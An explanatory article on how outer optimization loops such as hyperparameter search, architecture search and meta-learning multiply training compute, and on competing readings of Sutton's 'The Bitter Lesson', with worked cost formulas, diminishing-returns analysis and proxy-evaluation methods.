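# The compute cost of nested optimization loops and the bitter lesson

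## What is a nested optimization loop, and what does the bitter lesson claim?

A nested optimization loop improves a learning system by training it repeatedly, changing something about the training each time and keeping the changes that help. Ordinary machine learning has one loop, in which a program gradually adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on some body of data. Nesting adds a second loop around that one. The second loop takes a lot of compute because each of its steps includes a full run of the first, and researchers disagree about whether using that compute to train a bigger model would help more. Both sides can cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

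### Inner and outer loops

Suppose someone wants to train a small image classifier and does not know what learning rate to use. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training is slow if the rate is too small, but if it is too large, the parameters overshoot and the errors may never settle. Theory rarely gives the right value in advance, so the experimenter picks ten values between 0.0001 and 1, trains the same network from scratch with each, tests every network on images held back from training, and keeps the best.

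Each of the ten training runs is an inner loop. The outer loop chooses the learning rates and scores each one by the result of training. A trial consists of training and scoring one candidate, and the search space is the set of values the outer loop can propose. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip time, such as days on one graphics processor (GPU-days). Here the outer loop uses ten times the compute of a single run, and nine of the ten models are discarded.

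In symbols, let θ stand for the parameters, η for the learning rate and L(θ) for the error on the training data. One step of the inner loop replaces θ with

θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. After many such steps the run ends at some final parameters θ*(η), which depend on the learning rate. The outer loop looks for the η that makes V(θ*(η)) smallest, where V is the error on the held-back images. Computing V takes moments once the run has finished. But nobody gets θ*(η) without doing the training, or else accepting some cheaper approximation to it.

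An outer loop can change much more than a learning rate. The kinds that matter here are these:

- Hyperparameter search, of which the example is a case, tunes the settings that people otherwise fix by hand before training starts.
- Architecture search varies the structure of the network itself, meaning its layers and the connections between them.
- Work on learned optimizers replaces the update rule θ − η∇L(θ) with a rule that the outer loop has trained by using it in many inner loops, a process that researchers call meta-training.
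- Work on learned reinforcement learning rules does the same for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.
- AI agents can edit training code, run it and read the results; *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, with experiments in language modeling among its test cases.
- Human research fits the definition too, since a researcher who looks at last week's results, changes the method and trains again is running an outer loop by hand.

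### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform, by a wide margin, methods that rely on what people know about the problem.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, yet most researchers work as if the amount available were fixed. If it were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton accepts that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but says they do in practice because time spent on one is time lost to the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends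 to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

Four cases support the argument. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns a value function that estimates how well a position will turn out. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges or for hand-specified features such as SIFT (a method for describing distinctive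 points in an image), but modern networks use almost none of these and perform much better.

Sutton picks out search and learning from these cases as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. "Search" is narrower here than in "architecture search". The chess program searched over moves, and the speech and vision systems learned parameters from recordings and images. None of the four histories includes an automated search over designs. The only outer loop in them is human research, in which people chose the methods that then used the computation. The essay's evidence therefore applies to automated outer loops only by extension, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it about them.

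"The Bitter Lesson" closes by advising researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. Sutton writes that they should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity, and that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". Read strictly, this advice concerns knowledge of the world, so a system should learn about objects for itself. Sutton does not say there whether a system should also find its own architecture or learning rule.

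### Two ways to read it

A search over thousands of candidate architectures may produce an intricate and peculiar design, even if nobody put any knowledge of images or language into the search. Whether such a design is consistent with the bitter lesson depends on whether the lesson requires the design itself to be general or only the process that produced it.

On the scaling reading, the bitter lesson counts against nested optimization loops. Effort spent on clever designs loses to plain scaling, whether a person or a program did the designing. Sutton's remark that complicated methods are hard to scale applies to a complicated architecture whatever its origin, and his remark about time applies equally to compute. In the learning rate example, the right comparison for ten trials is a single run with ten times the compute and a guessed learning rate.

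The automation reading of the bitter lesson holds that design by hand loses out and that automated search should replace it. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made the fullest early case for this within months of Sutton's essay. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, starts from much the same history as Sutton. People first programmed vision systems by hand, then designed features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they trained systems that learned the features as well, which worked better and applied more widely. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in machine learning methods too. The proposal is an "AI-generating algorithm" with three parts: an outer loop that finds architectures, an outer loop that finds learning algorithms, and a process that generates the environments in which agents learn. Clune cites Sutton in support, arguing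 that such a system could use any amount of computation as it became available.

Clune has two further reasons for favoring an outer loop. First, the alternative looks daunting. Researchers would have to discover dozens or hundreds of building blocks (Clune lists convolution, attention, normalization, replay buffers and many more), find the right variant of each, and combine them into one machine despite their unpredictable interactions. Second, an outer loop has already produced general intelligence once. Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, made brains that learn well within a single lifetime. This shows that the approach can work, but it is a weak guide to how much compute it would need, since by Clune's own account evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation".

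Clune also acknowledged in 2019 that learning a learning algorithm takes a lot of computation. It requires training across many different tasks, and often differentiating through the entire training process (working out how each early choice affected the final result). Limits on computation and memory restricted how hard the tasks could be, how long they could last and how many steps the outer loop could take. Clune argued that training deep networks was also computationally demanding in 2010, and that the necessary computation would become available. He expected hand-built systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term, and said he was highly uncertain which path would reach general AI first.

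The step from learned features to learned designs is less direct than this suggests, because it adds an outer loop. Networks replaced SIFT without one. A single training run learned the features and the classifier together, using a gradient that gave the direction in which to adjust every parameter. A plain architecture search gets only one score from each training run, which is much less information for the cost. Falling compute prices do not remove this difference, because a developer who can suddenly afford a thousand small trials can also afford one much larger model. A fall in the cost of a trial relative to a full run would help Clune's case, and he points to techniques of that sort, such as surrogate models that predict how a candidate would score.

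The outcome also depends on what the outer loop rewards. In discussing how to generate training environments, Clune warns that for very ambitious goals, rewarding a direct measure of success often leads a search astray. Selecting bacteria by their performance on IQ tests would never have produced human intelligence, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Similarly, a search that ranks architectures by benchmark accuracy may refine existing designs and miss one that scores badly at first.

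### Evidence that would separate them

Both readings fit the cases of chess, Go, speech and vision, so deciding between them requires other evidence. The most direct test compares two designs at equal total compute. One is a searched or meta-learned design, whose total includes the compute used by the outer loop's trials. The other is a simple, familiar design that uses all its compute for training. If the simple design matches or wins, that favours the scaling reading. Many published comparisons leave out the search compute. A win for the searched design in such a comparison shows only that the design is good, which is consistent with the scaling reading.

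The designs need to be compared at more than one compute budget, because Sutton's claim is about what happens as computation grows. In all his cases, hand-built knowledge helped at first and then plateaued. A searched design that beats the standard one by a wide margin in small runs but by very little in large ones follows the same pattern, even though it was found automatically. An advantage that held steady or widened with scale would support Clune's view.

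Whether an outer loop is worth its compute also depends on how often its result can be reused. A learning rule that works on problems far from those in its meta-training has to be found only once, so the compute used to find it is spread over every later run. If the outer loop has to start afresh for each new task or model size, that compute is needed again each time. An outer loop that isn't worth its compute for one run may be worth it over a hundred, so evidence for one reading of the bitter lesson at one compute budget may not apply at another.

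### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the following week in *A Better Lesson*, and his objection applies to both readings. Brooks argues that people are still involved, but at different points in the process. The convolutional networks that succeeded in vision have a front end designed around the human idea that an object may appear anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by orders of magnitude. For most problems, somebody still has to design a suitable network and training regime. Somebody also has to build the data set, and Brooks thinks that choosing examples and labels to teach a network a particular fact is just as much a way of building knowledge in.

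Brooks's example is colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. A network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks said no person would make that mistake, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. More training images or a built-in stage for handling colour could fix the network, but either fix requires human thought. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper, because progress on chips was slowing, and he noted that the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a brain needs 20.

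The development of language models supports much of this. Kyle Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, developers have mostly focused on data and training environments rather than architecture. Cleaning one large scrape of the web, by removing repeated passages, cookie notices and similar text, cut it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Later, developers assembled whole curricula, with general text first and high-quality conversation or code afterwards. People designed these datasets and curricula, which is where Brooks said to look for human design.

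Sutton could reasonably reply that the lesson stands if each generation of methods needs less knowledge of the particular problem, even if people always have to supply some. His essay already grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so the two men mostly agree on the facts and disagree about the trend. Convolution encodes one broad fact about images and serves nearly every vision task, whereas the older systems needed many specific facts, and a chess expert's knowledge of pawn structure is no use outside chess.

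A bolder answer, on the automation reading, is to automate next the work that Brooks says people still do. Brooks can still ask who wrote the search space and chose the score, and Clune concedes that a researcher may have to supply some of the "materials", such as the type of artificial neuron. Experiments can test this objection by comparing designs drawn at random from a search space with the ones a search selects. If the random designs do about as well, the selected designs' performance is due mostly to the people who defined the space.

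### What Sutton has said since

Sutton did not endorse the argument, common by 2025, that the bitter lesson is a reason to build ever larger language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed with Patel's paraphrase of the essay, that tuning by human researchers can work but scales much worse than compute. But he called it an open question whether language models are an instance of the lesson, because they use massive computation but also take in a lot of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

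Sutton also described the outer loop that people run today, though he didn't call it that. Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but in Sutton's view nothing in it favours solutions that generalize well to new situations. He told Patel that when models do generalize well, it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that worked, and that modern deep learning uses no automated technique for this. Brooks, who had criticized Sutton, made a similar point.

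Patel then asked whether the lesson would still hold once millions of AI researchers, growing in number as fast as compute, could hand-craft solutions. Sutton was sceptical at first, noting that AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience alone. But he then played down his essay as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and said that what held for those seventy years need not hold for the next seventy. He said an AI with extra computing power would have to choose between making itself more capable and sending off copies to learn new things, and he did not know which it should do. That choice is similar to the one between a bigger inner loop and more trials.

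In July 2026 Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient, and need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". The lab aims to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts, the figure for the brain that Brooks had cited in arguing against him. Someone who read the bitter lesson purely as a case for scaling would have little reason to start such a company.

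Sutton's recent talks lean towards automation. The news site The Decoder reports that in a 2026 speech he called for AI that manages variation, evaluation and selective retention by itself over long periods, and urged his audience to "fully automate Creativity and Discovery!" *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"; Hu Hanyan, 2026) reports that in Shanghai on 19 July he again said researchers should let agents make discoveries for themselves. There he also presented OaK ("options and knowledge"), an architecture in which the agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them.

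But the automation Sutton has in mind is not nested the way Clune's is. For Sutton, learning never ends, and in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he objected even to the term "continual learning", because he considers all learning continual. Such an agent would try out changes to itself as it kept learning, without training a thousand models from scratch and discarding them. If that worked, a trial would no longer have to require a training run. Sutton told the Shanghai audience that he could not yet build OaK, and that general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

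## Why does an outer loop multiply the cost of training?

Until someone builds the kind of agent Sutton hopes for, nearly every outer loop has to train a new model to test whether each change helps.

### The cost formula

The compute that an outer loop uses is

N × R × C + N × P,

where N is the number of trials, R is the number of times each trial repeats the training, C is the compute for one inner run, and P is the compute needed to propose one candidate. In the learning rate example, R was 1 and P was negligible, so the total was 10C.

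Each design needs repeated runs because training is partly random. Two runs with identical settings start from different random parameters, take the data in a different order and finish with different scores. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, measured this variation by training several configurations of ResNet18, an image classifier, 128 times each. The scores were normally distributed for all but the worst configurations, and for the better ones the standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points of error. With that much noise, if two designs really differ by 0.1 points, one run of each would rank them wrongly more than a quarter of the time. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each design needs about 12 runs.

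*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compares optimizers by allowing each one 20 tuning trials per task and repeating the tuning five times, which makes 100 training runs per task for each optimizer. The score is the median of the five results. The benchmark limits tuning to 20 trials because more would have required too much compute.

The compute needed to propose candidates, P, is close to zero when a program picks them at random. A larger P can be worthwhile if better proposals reduce N. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the search that discovered Lion, an optimizer written as a short program, evaluated 30,000 candidates in a single run. Systems in which a language model writes the candidates usually evaluate tens. A search can also reduce C by training smaller models or stopping early, though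 *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) cautions that reliably identifying the best configuration often requires training the leading candidates in full.

### Loops on top of loops

An outer loop multiplies the compute needed for training because scoring each candidate requires running the entire loop inside it. Suppose one training run takes one GPU-hour and tuning its learning rate takes 100 runs. Comparing 100 update rules, each with its own tuned learning rate, then takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 runs. A further loop that compares 100 ways of searching for update rules repeats that comparison 100 times, which takes a million GPU-hours, or about 114 years on one GPU.

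Researchers usually avoid this by fixing some of the settings, but then a good design can lose because the settings happened to suit its rival. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of settings matters a great deal for small language models. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its parameters and data grow, and varied how many configurations they tried at each model size. With 4 configurations per size no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. At that rate, comparing how two architectures scale across four model sizes takes 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 training runs.

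Larger models need fewer trials. In the same experiments, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable error for a model with 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did for one with 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration, a random search needs about 36 trials at the smaller size and 9 at the larger. But the compute per trial rises much faster than the number of trials falls. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so a model 33 times larger, trained on 33 times as much data, takes about 1,100 times the compute. Nine trials of the larger model therefore take roughly 270 times as much compute as 36 trials of the smaller one. Lourie and colleagues' smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU, so they recommend doing the thorough tuning at that scale. They also point out that experiments, not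 the final training run, now make up most of the cost of developing a model.

### Total compute and elapsed time

The formula gives the amount of computation, not how long it takes. For example, 10,000 trials of one GPU-day each use 10,000 GPU-days in total, however they are scheduled. If a program chooses all the candidates in advance, 10,000 GPUs can finish the search in a day. If it runs 100 rounds of 100 trials and uses the results of each round to choose the next, the search takes 100 days and never needs more than 100 GPUs.

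Extra GPUs would not help the second search much, because each round must wait for the previous one to end. They could speed up only the individual runs, by splitting each one over several chips. This limit matters most for large models. If an inner run takes three months, an outer loop gets only four rounds a year.

### Zoph and Le's architecture search

The best-known example of an expensive outer loop is the architecture search that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran at Google Brain (*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). They set out to design a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

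The search used a second, much smaller neural network as a controller. This was a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, with two layers of 35 units. For each layer of the new network, it selected a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters, each from four options. It also selected which earlier layers would feed directly into the current one. The filter options give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵ possible designs, or about 10²⁷, before counting the connections.

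Each proposal then went through the following steps:

1. A GPU built the proposed network and trained it from scratch on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
2. The program measured its accuracy on 5,000 other images, took the best figure from the last five passes, and cubed it to get a reward. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks: accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.78.
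3. The program subtracted a baseline, a moving average of earlier results. If the difference was positive, it adjusted the controller to make every choice in that design more likely, and if negative, less likely.

In symbols, for a batch of m networks the controller's parameters moved in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ) (Rₖ − b),

where P(aₜ) is the probability the controller gave to its t-th choice, given the choices before it, Rₖ is the reward for network k, and b is the baseline. On average this direction is correct, but it is very noisy. A 15-layer design involves 45 choices of filter and 105 possible connections, and one number has to serve as the verdict on all 150. A useless choice in a good network gets the same encouragement as a useful one, and only over many networks does the difference show.

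One hundred copies of the controller ran at once, each training eight networks, so the search kept 800 GPUs busy. The first networks had six layers, and the depth increased by two layers after every 1,600 samples. The search trained 12,800 networks in total. Zoph and Le then took the most accurate one, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings in a small grid search, and trained it to completion. During the main search, every network used the same training settings, taken from a hand-designed network called DenseNet. This avoided a second nested loop to tune each network, but it favoured architectures that suited DenseNet's settings.

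The search took 28 days, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group. It therefore used 800 × 28 = 22,400 GPU-days (the paper prints "GPU-hours", evidently a slip). *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2021) also gives 28 days, but the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. Each GPU trained 16 networks one after another, so if the search took 28 days, each network took 42 hours on average.

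The best design from the search had 39 layers and an error rate of 4.47%, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%. A more parameter-efficient version of DenseNet, with 25.6 million parameters, had already reached 3.46%, although Zoph and Le did not consider that an exact comparison. The search therefore used 22,400 GPU-days to find a network that roughly matched the best hand-designed ones only after Zoph and Le made it five times bigger. This is a strong illustration of the bitter lesson if the lesson is read as a case for scaling.

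A similar search on language did better. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every word. It could try 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model.

### Why returns diminish

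Most of those 12,800 networks contributed little, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the quality of a random candidate follows a normal distribution. The chance that it lies more than z standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N candidates, the best should lie near the point where only one is expected to do better, which is where N × e^(−z²/2) = 1. Solving for z gives

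z ≈ √(2 ln N).

This overestimates somewhat for realistic N, but it has the right shape. The exact averages are:

| Number of trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Going from 100 trials to 10,000 takes 100 times as much compute and improves the best candidate by about 50%. The next hundredfold increase improves it by only 25%.

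Noise makes this worse, because the candidate with the best score is often one that was lucky. If random variation between runs is as large as the real differences between designs, picking the top scorer of 100 gains 1.77 standard deviations of real quality on average, instead of the 2.51 it would gain without noise. Spending the same 100 runs on 50 designs, twice each, gains 1.84, so repeats recover only a little of the loss.

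A normal distribution has no upper limit, whereas a real model has some lowest error that no choice of settings will beat. In their 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues worked out what happens near that limit. If F(y) is the chance that one random trial gets an error of y or less, the chance that the best of k trials does so is

1 − (1 − F(y))ᵏ.

Near the best settings, the error rises like the sides of a bowl. The volume of such a bowl implies that F(y) is proportional to (y − α)^(γ/2), where α is the lowest achievable error and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of directions in which changing the settings matters. The remaining gap, y − α, therefore shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/γ), where k is the number of trials. Running a hundred times more trials cuts the gap by a factor of 100 if γ is 2, by 10 if γ is 4, but by only 2.5 if γ is 10.

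Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 versions each of a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, and found that the theory, with an allowance for noise, fitted the results closely after only one or two trials. Returns therefore diminish in two ways. If few settings matter, a search soon gets so near the optimum that further trials can improve the score very little, whereas if many matter, there is still plenty of room for improvement but each gain takes far more trials than the last. *Show Your Work* (2019) shows how to use existing results to estimate the expected best score at each number of trials, and those curves flatten too.

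All of this assumes that the trials are independent. An outer loop that builds on its earlier results can do better. If each round tried 100 variations on the best design so far, and the variations were always spread as widely around it as the first candidates were around the average, ten rounds would gain about 25 standard deviations from 1,000 trials, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 independent draws. No real search manages this, because most changes to a good design make it worse, and better designs are harder to improve. But the potential gain explains why people accept the delay of working in rounds. In Zoph and Le's language experiment, the controller did better than random search on both its best design and the average of its top designs.

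### Gradients through a training run

Every outer loop described so far uses only the score that the inner run returns. Another approach is to calculate how the final error would respond to a small change in each setting. Estimating this from scores alone takes n + 1 training runs for n settings, one as a baseline and one with each setting changed slightly. Automatic differentiation, the method already used to train neural networks, calculates all n responses together with a small multiple of the compute of one run. This makes it possible to adjust millions of settings at once, such as a separate weight for every training example.

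Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call the result a metagradient. To see how it works, let sₜ be the state of training after t steps, meaning the parameters plus anything else the optimizer keeps track of, and let z be the settings. Each step computes a new state from the old one and z. After T steps, the error V on held-back data depends on z through every step along the way, so

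dV/dz = Σₜ (∂V/∂sₜ)(∂sₜ/∂z),

where ∂sₜ/∂z counts only the direct effect of z on step t. The other factor, ∂V/∂sₜ, measures how much a small disturbance at step t would change the final error. The calculation starts from the last step, where this is easy to find, and works backwards, getting each value from the one after it.

Working backwards requires the training states in reverse order, but training produces them forwards. Storing them all takes a lot of memory. A model with a billion parameters at 4 bytes each fills 4 gigabytes, so 100,000 training steps fill 400 terabytes. Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two extra numbers per parameter, would triple that. Differentiating through training in the most direct way takes even more memory, because it also stores the intermediate results of every operation within each step. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes terabytes even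 for MNIST, a toy problem of recognizing handwritten digits.

Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the states and rerunning parts of the training to recover the others. Engstrom and colleagues' version, called REPLAY, splits the run into k segments and stores the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into k parts, and continues until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. For a run of T steps, it stores about k × log_k(T) states at a time and repeats the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 100,000 steps and k = 10, this reduces storage from 400 terabytes to about 50 states, or 200 gigabytes, but requires six training runs plus the backward calculation. All randomness in training has to be fixed in advance so that the reruns reproduce the same states.

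An exact metagradient can still be useless, because going back through the run multiplies together one factor for each step. Over 10,000 steps, the product would be about 10⁴³ if each factor were 1.01, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ if each were 0.99. Engstrom and colleagues found that for standard training methods, metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the settings. They had to alter the training routine so that its outcome changed smoothly with the settings. They then doubled the previous leader's improvement in a competition to select training data for an image-and-text model. For the learning rate schedule of a CIFAR-10 network, though, metagradients only matched the result of a grid search. This is roughly what one would expect, since selecting data involves a huge number of choices, while a learning rate schedule can be described with a handful.

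### Cheaper ways to get an outer gradient

A common shortcut is truncation, in which the outer loop differentiates through only a short stretch of training. For the billion-parameter model, a stretch of 100 steps means storing 400 gigabytes. A short stretch also keeps the product of factors from exploding or vanishing. But the gradient then reflects only the error at the end of the stretch, which biases the result, as Goldie and colleagues note. For example, lowering the learning rate quickly damps the random jitter in the parameters, so the error drops within 100 steps, but it also slows down the thousands of steps that follow. The truncated gradient captures only the first effect, so the outer loop will choose learning rates that are too low.

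Implicit differentiation does not need the history of the run at all. Suppose the inner loop minimizes a training error L(θ, λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and suppose it reaches the minimum θ*. The gradient of L with respect to θ is zero there, and it must stay zero if λ changes slightly and θ* moves with it. This condition fixes how θ* moves:

dθ*/dλ = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂λ,

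where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. Only the final parameters appear in the formula, so the memory needed does not grow with the length of training. For a billion parameters, however, H has 10¹⁸ entries, and no one can store it, let alone invert it. Practical methods approximate the answer with a series of products between H and a vector, each of which costs a few times as much as an ordinary gradient. The method also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which large models rarely do, and it works only for settings that change where the minimum is. The learning rate affects how training gets to a minimum but does not appear in L, so the formula gives it a gradient of zero.

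Evolution strategies do without differentiation. Let φ stand for the outer parameters, for example the weights of a learned optimizer. The outer loop adds random noise to φ to make n slightly different versions, uses each in a full inner run, and scores the results. It then moves φ towards the versions that did well:

φ ← φ + (a/(nσ)) Σᵢ εᵢ F(φ + σεᵢ),

where εᵢ is the noise in version i, σ is its size, F is the score and a is the step size. No states need storing, long runs cause no explosion, and all n runs can go on in parallel. Goldie and colleagues add that the n versions perform the same sequence of operations with different numbers, so one GPU can process many of them together. This is much harder when each candidate is a different program, as in the search that found Lion.

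An outer loop multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of inner runs. If it tests 1,000 versions of the outer parameters at each of 1,000 steps, it trains a million models. With more outer parameters, each step becomes noisier and needs more versions. Even so, Goldie and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which evolution often found better learning rules than metagradients did, and they used evolution for most of their experiments. They say that some meta-training experiments use thousands of TPU-months of compute (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning), as training the learned optimizer VeLO did.

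### The cost of rerunning evolution

Biological evolution is the limiting case of an outer loop. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation evolution took and used the figure as a high-end guess at what training a transformative AI might require, assuming that human designers search about as efficiently as natural selection did. Nervous systems appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor since then had a brain like a nematode worm's, performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. (A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own calculation comes to 10⁴¹.) GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took around 10²³ FLOP to train, so rerunning evolution would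 take about as much computation as training GPT-3 10¹⁸ times. In terms of the cost formula, almost all of this comes from the number of trials, since a worm that lives for a couple of weeks performs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP. Cotra gave this scenario a weight of 10% in the overall forecast. The main criticism is that the estimate counts only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that a simulation would also have to compute the animals' environment, because neurons respond to what is around them. He thought this could add many orders of magnitude, depending on whether something like Minecraft would do or the simulation needed a whole planet with an atmosphere. The estimate could also be too high, because nothing in nature kept populations small to save computation, and a search designed to do so might need far fewer animals.

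## Can cheaper trials stand in for full training runs?

The obvious way to reduce the compute an outer loop uses is to replace full training runs with a proxy, such as a smaller model or a shorter run. The outer loop only compares candidates, so a proxy can be useful even if every score it gives is wrong. Researchers therefore judge a proxy by whether it ranks candidates in the same order as full training does.

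### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by going through every pair of candidates:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

Suppose full training ranks four designs A, B, C, D and a proxy ranks them A, B, D, C. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have a value near 0. Another common measure is Spearman's coefficient, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the number of places each of the K candidates moves between the rankings. In this example, ρ is 0.8.

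If proxy scores and true quality both follow normal distributions and have correlation r, picking the top proxy scorer of N candidates gains, on average, r times as much quality as picking the true best. A proxy with a correlation of 0.7 that uses a hundredth of the compute per trial would gain 1.76 standard deviations from 100 candidates, compared with 2.51 from full runs, or 70% of the benefit for 1% of the compute. Using the same compute as the 100 full runs for 10,000 proxy trials would gain 0.7 × 3.85 = 2.70, only slightly more than the full runs, and with a correlation below about 0.65 it would gain less. Such a proxy is therefore much more useful for saving compute than for finding better designs with the same compute.

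### Smaller models and shorter runs

In *EcoNAS*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested which ways of reducing training compute preserve the ranking of networks. They trained 50 randomly generated image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in full, then again under 200 settings that used less compute, with narrower networks, smaller images, fewer passes through the data or only part of the data.

Some of these shortcuts harmed the ranking much less than others. For the same number of training steps, a few passes through all the data ranked the networks better than many passes through part of it. Lowering the image resolution usually made the ranking worse. Narrower networks took less compute and generally improved the ranking, perhaps because they overfitted less. Adding passes helped most between 30 and 60 passes, and helped less after that.

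Their chosen proxy cut the initial channels from 36 to 8, the image width from 32 pixels to 8, and the passes over the training data from 600 to 60. By their rule of thumb, each pass took about 1/256 of the usual compute, so a trial took about 1/2,560 of the compute of a full run. The proxy's ranking of architectures had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from full runs. The proxy behind AmoebaNet, a leading architecture search of the time, used much more compute but had reached only 0.70.

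The complete EcoNAS search took 8 GPU-days, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet. Its best design had an average error of 2.62%, compared with 2.55% and 3.34% for two AmoebaNet designs. Using less compute per trial accounts for only part of this roughly 400-fold saving, because EcoNAS also evaluated about 1,000 networks to AmoebaNet's 20,000, a 20-fold reduction. Better rankings also let Zhou and colleagues retrain only their top five designs in full, whereas an earlier search had retrained 250.

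### Successive halving

EcoNAS also gave promising candidates more training than poor ones. Every network got 20 passes, the best then continued to 40, and the best of those to 60. The final design had an error of 2.60%, compared with 2.94% when every network got 35 passes, for the same total number of passes.

Successive halving is a stricter version of the same idea. The outer loop trains all the candidates briefly, discards the worse half, doubles the training of the rest, and repeats. With 64 candidates and a full run of 64 passes, it goes as follows:

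| Candidates left | Passes each has completed | Passes added in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 64 | 32 |

The total is 256 passes, or four full runs, whereas training all 64 candidates in full would take 4,096. The method finds the best candidate only if that candidate is never in the bottom half, even after 1/64 of its training. A more cautious schedule gives all 64 candidates eight passes and then trains the best eight to the end. That takes 960 passes, still less than a quarter of the 4,096.

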